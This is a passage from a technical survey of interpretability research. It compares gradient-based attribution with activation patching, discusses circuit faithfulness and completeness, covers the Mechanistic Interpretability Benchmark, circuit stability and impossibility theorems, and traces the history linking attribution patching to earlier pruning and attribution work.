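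The outcome also depends on how the researcher compares heatmaps and which images they use. Some similarity measures separated trained from randomised models even when their heatmaps looked alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate models to recognise each. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the check by highlighting the object the model had learned to recognise. The check is harder to interpret when an image contains a single object, because a heatmap that outlines the object can look right whatever the model has learned.

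Researchers still use the randomisation check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that use unmodified gradients gave different results when the weights were randomised. Attribution patching and integrated gradients also use unmodified gradients, so the check is more relevant to AttnLRP, RelP and GIM, which alter the backward pass. But passing the check is weak evidence of quality, because a method that passes would still pass if the signs of all its scores were reversed.

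### Exact patches and circuit tests

Mechanistic researchers test scores in two ways. They compare each component's score with the effect of patching that component exactly, or they use the scores to build a circuit and test the whole circuit. For the second test, let m(C) be the metric when everything outside circuit C is ablated, m(M) the metric for the full model, and m(∅) the metric when everything is ablated. Arora and colleagues define the two circuit measures as

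$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

M∖C is the model without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it.

A small model shows how these tests can disagree. Suppose the metric is min(a + b, 1) + c, and a fourth component, d, has no effect. All four components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the metric is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Components a and b are redundant, since either alone is enough to bring min(a + b, 1) to 1.

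The table compares exact patching with integrated gradients. The exact patching score is the amount the metric falls when one component is patched in the clean run. Integrated gradients moves all the components together. Each circuit contains the components with a score above zero.

| | Exact patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score of b | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score of c | 1 | 1 |
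| Score of d | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of scores (total change is 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Circuit | c | a, b, c |
| Circuit faithfulness (best is 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Circuit completeness (best is 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

Exact patching matches the exact effects by definition, but it fails the completeness axiom and produces a circuit that explains half the behaviour. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom and passes both circuit tests, but it scores a and b at 0.5 each when their exact effects are zero. Its scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the exact effects, so a high correlation does not rule out such errors.

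The two circuit measures can also give conflicting results. The circuit of a and c has a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it leaves b in place, and b alone preserves half the behaviour. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would not discover that b matters.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

For years, most new methods came with their own task, model and measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit track uses four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the existing ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used only on tasks it can do reasonably well. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart, and researchers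 can submit circuits for evaluation on a private test set.

Each method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark measures faithfulness f at each size k and computes two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly circuits produce the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the full model, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the full model perfectly, but CMD is 0.5. A method can raise its CPR by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

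The benchmark also includes a small model that the team trained to perform the indirect object task through a known circuit. For this model, the measure is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge inside the known circuit above a random edge outside it. The table shows the AUROC scores and some of the CMD results.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Llama, indirect object | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, colours | Llama, harder ARC |
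|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, input path | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activation path | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

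Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with the input path is best on average on both CPR and CMD. Its lead over plain EAP on CMD is small, with averages of 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP across the 11 combinations of task and model. Without the result for the indirect object task in Qwen, EAP would be slightly ahead.

Exact edge patching did very well on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen, and it ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had enough compute to run it on only a few examples, and it measures each edge's effect separately, although the benchmark ablates many edges at once. The second reason is the problem with a and b in the small model. But uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges to keep by ablating many of them together, was not the best method either.

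Circuits of whole nodes scored poorly partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges towards a circuit's size, so these circuits cannot be as small as circuits of edges. Methods that used corrupted activations beat versions that used average values. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also ablates with corrupted activations.

A method's CMD score gives little information about the small circuits that researchers most want to read, even when it is close to zero, the best possible value. The integral gives every percentage point of circuit size equal weight, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges determine only about a tenth of the score. If a method's circuits failed completely up to 1 per cent of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 2 per cent on, its CMD would be about 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent is about 325 edges, more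 than most people could interpret.

Later papers have used the same measures. Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark. On Llama 3.1, it had the lowest CMD on three tasks and the second lowest on two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One entrant tried to isolate the effects of complete paths through the model.

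A second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a known variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Researchers swap the proposed features between two prompts and check whether the output changes as it should if those features represent the variable. Selecting SAE features worked no better than selecting ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. On the easier ARC questions in Gemma, swaps meant to change the answer token worked 70 per cent of the time with SAE features and 82 per cent with ordinary dimensions, averaged over layers. The best method, distributed alignment search, uses the known variable to learn its directions, an advantage SAEs do not have.

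*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that such benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, and that researchers have hardly begun to test explanations of what those components do. A circuit could therefore have a perfect CMD even if the explanations of its components were completely wrong.

### Stability under resampling

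A circuit can pass these tests and still depend on the prompts a researcher used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this dependence for the EAP family of methods on indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

Researchers measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching each one on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the mean. Some of this variation is real, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty in the average to about a tenth of the mean, but this may not be enough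 to decide which of many edges with similar scores belong in the circuit.

To test the circuits themselves, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and reran the search on each. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their edges. Newly generated prompts and paraphrases gave more stable circuits, with averages of 0.79 and 0.80.

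The method's settings mattered more. The researchers tried seven combinations of gradient method, averaging method and replacement value on the instruction-tuned Llama model, and compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit. On the greater-than task, six combinations produced circuits whose top prediction differed from the model's on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts. One of these six circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.09 with the median circuit. Two almost entirely different circuits can therefore perform equally well, so error rates can't be used to choose between them.

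The results on the other two tasks are less informative because the circuits matched the model poorly. On indirect object identification, they had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. On subject–verb agreement, they disagreed on at least 73 per cent. Circuits this poor can be expected to differ from each other, and they provide little evidence about circuits that work. The Jaccard index is also very sensitive in small circuits. For example, two six-edge circuits that share three edges score only 0.33.

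Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all edges equally, so a circuit it rates as unstable could still contain a stable core. They distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit the behaviour equally well no matter how much data there is. Their experiments cannot separate the two. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over 100 resampled datasets.

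### Consistency and specificity

A model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts within a single task, and one circuit for the whole task would then blend them. Li and Subramani examined this possibility in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) by measuring how much the circuits for individual prompts overlap. They used EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they kept the top 10 per cent of nodes. They defined a task's circuit as the nodes kept for at least half of the prompts.

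The task circuit covered a median of 89 per cent of each prompt's circuit with EAP-IG and 78 per cent with RelP when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs. It covered only about 4 per cent when the nodes were individual neurons.

One test of specificity sets a task's circuit to zero and compares the drop in accuracy on that task with the drop from zeroing other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, zeroing the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the others when the circuits were found with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with RelP. For circuits made of neurons, the differences were 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 points with RelP.

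Specificity is probably low because removing whole MLPs damages almost anything the model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Li and Subramani add that this overlap does not necessarily mean the method failed, because models may reuse the same components for many tasks.

The low consistency of neuron circuits is harder to judge because the circuits are so large. These models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so a circuit with 10 per cent of them has at least 22,900. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. Most of the neurons in Li and Subramani's circuits may therefore have small, noisy scores that vary from prompt to prompt. Even 4 per cent of such a circuit is roughly 1,000 neurons, which could include a stable core. Neurons were still much less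 consistent than heads and MLPs when Li and Subramani tried smaller circuits, but even the smallest, at 1 per cent, had more than 2,000 neurons.

Changing the attribution method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For heads and MLPs, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

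### Whether the impossibility results carry over

A proof from the attribution literature appears to undermine integrated gradients, however accurately researchers compute it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) examines the use of attribution scores to infer how a model would behave if an input changed. It covers methods that satisfy the completeness axiom and are linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular attribution method, have both properties.

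"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that, for moderately flexible classes of models, scores from methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP can't guarantee that a user does better than random guessing without strong assumptions about the data or the training method. This applies to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and to advising someone on what to change to get a different decision.

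Two functions of one input show why completeness can be a problem. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of zero, any complete method must give x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so a user cannot tell from the score whether a small increase in x will raise or lower the function.

Researchers usually use activation patching to measure how much the output changes between two specific values. Patching x from 1 to 0, for example, changes the output of both functions by −1. When only one component varies, a complete method's score must match the effect of the patch. When several components vary together, as a and b do in the small model, the scores need not match the effects of patching each component individually.

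The theorem also concerns what someone can infer from scores alone, whereas a researcher with access to the network can run the patch and measure its effect. People can test input attributions the same way, by changing a pixel and rerunning a classifier, but mechanistic researchers treat the intervention as the main evidence and use the score to choose it. Many of their scores also fall outside the theorem because they don't satisfy the completeness axiom. Attribution patching, EAP-IG and RelP with two prompts all violate it in general, although this doesn't make them better predictors.

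The criticism still applies when researchers use a score to predict the effect of an intervention they have not run. It also applies when they discard a component because of its low score and never patch it. The functions f and g show why a score measured between 0 and 1 need not predict what happens outside that range. Some interventions do go outside it. Arora and colleagues multiplied neuron activations by factors as low as −4, and Ameisen and colleagues pushed learned features well below zero.

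Other proofs concern correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and retraining gives a model that uses either the first or the second. A faithful ranking must change with the model, so it can't be stable across training runs. This matters less for the scores that circuit studies give heads and neurons, because a circuit study usually concerns one trained model. It matters more for SAEs, because retraining an SAE can produce a different dictionary for the same model.

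*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the small model, treating a and b as a group gives the right effect of 1, but the researcher has to know which components to group.

### Redundant causes and the limits of patching

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller argues that exact patching is itself an imperfect standard. Researchers who use it rely on the philosopher David Lewis's idea of causal dependence, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. When two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing just one leaves the effect unchanged, so patching finds no dependence on either. Mueller argues that interpretability research will systematically miss such causes.

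The argument matters for every study that measures attribution error against exact patches. In the small model, a method that scores both a and b at zero has no error on this measure, while integrated gradients appears wrong. Redundancy also occurs in real models, for example in GPT-2 small's backup heads and in attention self-repair.

One response is to patch in the other direction as well. Restoring either a or b in the corrupted run raises the metric by 1, so both are detected. The reverse problem occurs when two components are both necessary, because restoring only one does nothing. Using both directions covers these simple cases, but not every combination. If the metric is min(a + b, 1) × min(c + d, 1), patching any one component has no effect in either direction, although the four together determine the output. Integrated gradients with all four moving together gives each a score of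 0.25.

Patching components in groups would find the effect, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 487,000 groups of three. GIM estimates some joint effects without testing every group, but it relies on an assumption about how the components interact. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict circuits from a model's graph. One motivation is that the effect of intervening on one path can depend on another path into the same component.

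Circuit tests are less vulnerable because they ablate many components at once. They would show that a circuit containing only component c explains half the behaviour. However, ablation may still produce combinations of activations that never occur together on a real prompt, even if each one occurs separately.

Mueller considers interventions more faithful than methods based only on correlation and does not recommend abandoning them. He suggests finding circuits with more varied data, then testing them on data that differs in controlled ways. His other objection, that an effect can disappear along a chain of causes, would not apply if every path passed through the intermediate component. The whole residual stream meets this condition but is too large to interpret, and there is no reason to expect a single head, neuron or learned feature to meet it.

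## The papers and people that link the two traditions

Mechanistic interpretability researchers test gradient scores by comparing them with the exact effect of changing each component. Researchers who prune neural networks, removing parts of a trained network so that it runs faster, were making a similar comparison by 2017. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much deleting each part of an image classifier would change the loss (the error that training minimises). They also deleted the parts one at a time, measured the real changes, and called the resulting ranking the oracle. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues also used "oracle" for a perfect ranking when they measured how quickly attribution patching finds the most important components.

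### Gradient scores for internal units before 2023

Molchanov and colleagues scored feature maps, each of which is the output of one filter across the whole image. To first order, setting a feature map h to zero changes the loss L by −h·∇L. They ignored the sign and, up to a scaling factor, used

$$\text{score}_h = \big|\,h\cdot\nabla_h L\,\big|$$

Apart from the absolute value, this is attribution patching with the loss as the metric and zero as the baseline. They used it for a different purpose, though, repeatedly deleting the lowest-scoring feature maps and briefly retraining the network, without needing to know what any feature map did. Kramár and colleagues trace the same estimate back to *PerforatedCNNs*, a 2016 paper in which Figurnov and colleagues sped up image classifiers by skipping redundant convolutions.

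In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig scored transformer attention heads. They imagined multiplying each head's output h by a number ξ, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 if the head is removed. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to ξ is h·∇L, the same score as for feature maps. They averaged the absolute value of this score over many examples and pruned the heads with the lowest averages.

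Suppose a head's output is (2, −1) and the gradient of the loss is (0.3, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so removing the head would lower the loss by an estimated 0.5. The score ignores the sign, so this head scores as high as one whose removal would raise the loss by 0.5. This is awkward for pruning, because the model would do better without the first head, but it suits a circuit search, which should also find heads that work against the right answer.

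The head score reached circuit research by 2023, when the ACDC paper used a version called HISP (head importance score for pruning) as a baseline, which ACDC outperformed. Syed and colleagues mention HISP when explaining how they report edge attribution patching, since both methods rank components and keep the top k.

Other researchers scored internal units to explain a network rather than shrink it. Conductance divided the change in a classifier's output among its hidden neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah and colleagues published in 2018, scored hidden units of an image classifier by a linear approximation of their effect on the output. It aimed to build visual interfaces that show both what a unit detects and how much it matters to the classification. Nanda contrasts this with earlier work that used hidden activations only to draw saliency maps over the input.

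*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a 2021 paper by Dai, Dong and colleagues, applied integrated gradients to the MLP neurons of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. BERT had to complete factual statements, such as one naming a country's capital. They scored each neuron by moving its activation from zero to its actual value, with the probability of the right answer as the metric. They kept neurons that scored highly on several wordings of the same fact, and checked them by suppressing and amplifying their activations. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used the same kind of path for learned features.

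Most later circuit work uses a different metric. Nanda advises against using probability because it is exponential in the log-probability. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer is −8 on the corrupted prompt and close to 0 on the clean one. A patch that recovers half of this difference raises the probability only from 0.03 to 1.8 per cent, so it appears to have almost no effect.

### The origin of attribution patching

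Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022, and published it as a blog post in 2023, after leaving the company. Of the later papers discussed below, two cite the post as 2022 and two as 2023. Nanda describes the post as a write-up of an incomplete project and gives much of the credit to the interpretability team at the time, Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. According to the acknowledgements, Olah helped spark the idea and suggested looking at gradient-based approximations.

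Olah, who suggested approximating patches with gradients, was also the first author of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which had already used gradients to score hidden units. This is the most direct personal link between the earlier attribution work and attribution patching, although the acknowledgements don't record what prompted the suggestion.

In the related-work section of the post, Nanda traces activation patching to causal mediation analysis and discusses gradient-based attribution separately. Nanda names integrated gradients as a favourite method and says that researchers normally apply it to inputs, but that it "easily transfers to model internals". Nanda had not found any work that focused on using gradients to approximate the small, counterfactual changes made in patching.

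The earlier pruning papers used the same first-order estimate as Nanda, but they compared each activation with zero, whereas he compared it with its value on a closely matched prompt. Nanda's related-work section, which he calls brief and incomplete, does not mention pruning. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, noted that researchers had used similar formulations to prune networks.

Nanda's post also includes a score called "attention attribution" that needs no second prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, which is gradient times input applied to attention. For example, an attention weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.009, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 1 scores 0.2. On the indirect object task, sorting heads by their largest score recovered many of the important ones. Nanda warns that, like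 other scores with a baseline of zero, attention attribution may pick up effects that a corrupted prompt would cancel.

The post also contains an early form of an idea that LRP and attribution graphs share. Nanda suggests freezing attention patterns and expects attribution patching to work well when they are frozen. Kramár and colleagues report that Nanda also recommended treating the denominator in layer normalisation as fixed. Ali and colleagues had published both operations as LRP rules in 2022, but Nanda's related-work section does not mention LRP.

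Kramár and colleagues explored the fixed denominator in an appendix. They expected it to help most when patching the residual stream, but left the experiments to future work. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues, again including Nanda, froze both attention and normalisation in their transcoder graphs. A mechanistic interpretability researcher could therefore have learned of both operations by then without reading an LRP paper.

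### What the main papers cite

The table shows which earlier methods appear in Nanda's related-work section and in the reference lists of four later papers. "Early pruning" means the work of Figurnov, Molchanov or Michel and their colleagues, and "LRP" means any paper on layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Source | Early pruning | Integrated gradients | Conductance | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, related work | no | yes | no | no |
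| Syed and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Kramár and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |
| Arora and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes |

Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues did the main early tests of attribution patching on language models. Both groups place patching in the literature on causality, and neither cites any of the three attribution methods. Kramár and colleagues trace patching to work from 1992 and 2001 on direct and indirect effects, and give pruning as the precedent for the gradient estimate.

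Researchers may know of a method and still not cite it. Nanda called integrated gradients a favourite in the 2023 post, but the 2024 paper by Kramár, Nanda and their colleagues does not cite the method. Reference lists show which earlier work researchers chose to credit, and a short paper can leave out a lot, as with Syed and colleagues, who cite only 21 works.

Integrated gradients entered circuit research by name in 2024, when Hanna and colleagues used it to score edges and Marks and colleagues used it to score learned features. Conductance reappeared later, when Arora and colleagues cited both the original 2018 paper on it and the paper that made it faster to compute. No other group in the table cites either paper.

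Syed and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not cite the randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues, which test whether an explanation changes when the model's weights change. The omission matters most for RelP, which alters the backward pass, although comparison with exact patches tests the claims made for it more directly.

None of the four later papers cites *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* or *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. It is surprising that Arora and colleagues don't cite the first in their paper, because they survey the ways of applying integrated gradients inside a model and also look for circuits of MLP neurons.

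### Shared authors and venues

Edge attribution patching began as a hackathon prototype at ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI alignment. According to Syed and colleagues, Syed and Rager proposed combining attribution patching with ACDC, and Conmy, who had led the work on ACDC, advised them to score edges rather than nodes. Nanda had already described in his post how to estimate the effect of patching the connection between any two components, and hoped that attribution patching would help ACDC. Conmy gave feedback on that post, and Syed and colleagues thank Nanda for a discussion and Kramár for suggestions.

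Nanda's post also called for researchers to "red team" attribution patching by looking for important false negatives. Kramár and Nanda's group at Google DeepMind did this a year later. The first three papers in the table therefore come from people who were reading and commenting on one another's work, which may help explain why Syed et al. and Kramár et al. cite similar sources.

Syed and colleagues presented their method as a poster at Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB), a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. This shows that the organisers considered the work relevant, but not that people who develop input attribution methods took it up. The paper also appeared in the 2024 proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language, which hosted the 2025 competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

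Several authors connect circuit research with older research on language models. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the 2020 paper that used causal mediation to study gender bias, the earliest work resembling activation patching that Nanda cites. He and Aaron Mueller also co-wrote a 2021 causal analysis of how language models handle syntactic agreement. Both later worked with Marks and Rager on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which uses subject–verb agreement as a test case. Belinkov also co-wrote the paper that introduced EAP-IG, and he and Mueller worked on the benchmark.

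RelP is the clearest case of people from the two traditions writing a paper together. Its co-authors Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and Oliver Eberle work in the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin and at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. Eberle co-wrote the 2022 paper on LRP for transformers with Klaus-Robert Müller, who also co-wrote the original LRP paper. In 2024, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Müller adapted LRP to Mamba, another type of language model.

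The other two authors are Ashkan Khakzar and Nanda. Khakzar had published on attribution for image classifiers, including a 2022 paper on how to judge explanations, and had written about mechanistic interpretability and cognitive science. Rezaei Jafari completed the project's foundational experiments during MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, according to the paper. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that methods developed for feature attribution "can be effectively integrated into mechanistic interpretability".

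LRP researchers also worked on circuits without such a collaboration. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, several of whom had developed AttnLRP. The paper uses LRP scores to compress a model and to find circuits, so it combines pruning, input attribution and circuit research, which the earlier papers had mostly kept separate.

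### How the communities formed

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe give a history of the split between interpretability communities in their 2024 paper *Mechanistic?*. They distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic":

- In the narrow technical sense, a mechanistic explanation makes a causal claim about how a model produces its behaviour.
- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts as mechanistic.
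- In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to work by a particular community that calls itself mechanistic.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers interpretability research in general.

Several of the older methods are mechanistic in some senses of the word but not others. Conductance is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it scores hidden neurons, but it came from outside the mechanistic community. Dai and colleagues changed the activations of their knowledge neurons and measured the effect, so their paper is arguably also mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. Gradient times input on pixels is mechanistic only in the broad cultural sense.

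Kowalska and Kwaśnicka summarise the history, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe. Mechanistic interpretability began with vision models, and its researchers published much of their early work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) formed their own interpretability community, mostly unaware of that work. The two groups came into contact after mechanistic researchers turned to transformers and began engaging with academia. Many NLP researchers accused them of rediscovering existing methods, and mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

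The communities also used different names for the same procedures. Syed and colleagues list interchange interventions, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing as earlier names for activation patching. Labels have also moved between communities. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect information in a model's activations. It predates mechanistic interpretability, but researchers now often describe it as a mechanistic method.

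This history concerns NLP interpretability, which only partly overlaps with the attribution tradition. NLP researchers also used probing and causal interventions, and many attribution methods came from work on images. The dispute over rediscovery is therefore only indirect evidence of how mechanistic researchers regarded integrated gradients or LRP.

Publication counts are a poor measure of the size of the mechanistic community. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database and found 960 works from 2024 about "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". They point out that such databases leave out blogs and forums, and that some relevant papers never use the word "mechanistic". Such a search would miss Nanda's post on attribution patching, for example.

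## Whether the traditions are merging or sharing tools

Mechanistic interpretability researchers now routinely use gradient times input, integrated gradients and rules from LRP, and a few people have published in both traditions. This overlap is not enough to show that the traditions are merging, because two fields can share mathematics and remain separate. For example, physicists use the heat equation to study how heat spreads, and financial analysts use a version of it to price options.

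Four conditions would give "merging" a definite meaning:

- Common questions: researchers in both traditions want to know the same thing about a network.
- Common objects of explanation: they explain the output in terms of the same kinds of parts.
- Common standards of success: a good explanation in one tradition also counts as good in the other.
- A common literature: they read, cite and build on the same work.

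The researchers discussed below do not propose this list. A very strict version of it would be useless because even mechanistic interpretability would fail it, since some of its researchers study attention heads and others study learned features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, because different divisions suit different purposes. A merged field could therefore contain several kinds of explanation, as long as researchers treated them as contributions to one inquiry.

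### The case for a merger

In a 2025 position paper, Zhang and colleagues at Harvard University argue for a unified view of attribution. They add a third type, data attribution, which scores training examples by their influence on a model's output. In all three types, they say, researchers look for a function that scores each item in a set of input features, training examples or internal components. They write that the methods "differ primarily in their perspectives rather than techniques".

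Their main evidence is a table that sorts methods by technique. The version below gives examples from it, with "empty" where they list no method.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing items directly | occlusion | leave-one-out | causal tracing, ACDC |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Other values from game theory | five methods | Data Banzhaf | empty |
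| Learned masks | two methods | empty | two methods |
| First-order gradients | gradient times input | gradient dot products | attribution patching, edge attribution patching |
| Second-order gradients | Integrated Hessians | influence functions | empty |
| Gradients along a path | integrated gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
| Fitted linear models | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Most rows apply one idea to different items. In the top row, a researcher covers a pixel and reruns the model, removes a training example and retrains the model, or overwrites an activation and reruns the later layers. Shapley values average an item's effect over the sets of other items that might be present. In the bottom row, the researcher fits a linear model to predict the output based on which items are present, then uses its coefficients as scores.

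Zhang and colleagues also suggest a deeper link. They cite a 2022 result that eight feature attribution methods, including occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model g to the full model f around an input x:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here Z is the neighbourhood that supplies the comparison points ξ, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f. The eight methods differ only in their choice of Z and ℓ. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that component attribution does the same thing over the space of a model's components.

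The toy metric 3a − a² makes the hypothesis look plausible, although they do not use this example. A straight line fitted to the curve very close to a = 0 has a slope of 3, which is the attribution patching score for a move from 0 to 1. A line fitted at only 0 and 1 has a slope of 2, which is the exact effect of the patch. The estimate and the intervention are both linear approximations, but over different neighbourhoods.

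If the three types are one problem, a technique that works for one should be worth trying on the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the empty cells as research ideas, except for learned masks for training data, because learning a mask over a whole training set together with the model would be infeasible. They suggested trying second-order gradients on components, and in 2026 Zhang and Wang did this with their curvature correction for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang claim to be first only for models with at least 8 billion parameters. They also cite Integrated Hessians and influence functions, the second-order methods in the other two columns, as evidence that a network's curvature is informative and practical to compute.

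Zhang and Wang used Integrated Hessians to correct patch estimates, which is the kind of transfer a unified view predicts, but the technique needed to be changed for its new use. It added a quarter of the quadratic term δᵀHδ, while the Taylor expansion requires half. For 3a − a², as a goes from 0 to 1, that would change the estimate from 3 to 2.5, when the true effect is 2. They explain that Integrated Hessians is designed to measure how pairs of features interact, not to correct an estimate. Their five-step correction was more accurate on all nine tasks where they compared the two.

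The row for gradients along a path is the weakest evidence in the table. Integrated gradients follows a path between two values of the input, TracIn follows the steps of training, and path patching follows a route through the network's components. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these are different kinds of path and that the methods share an idea but not an algorithm. Conductance or EAP-IG would have been a better entry for components, since both average gradients between two values, as integrated gradients does.

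They also argue for less than a merger of the two traditions. They call component attribution a key branch of mechanistic interpretability rather than the whole field, and they don't count sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as component attribution in the strict sense, because SAEs learn new components instead of scoring existing ones. Even if they are right about how researchers score components, their thesis doesn't cover how researchers find those components or work out what the components do.

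### The case for borrowing

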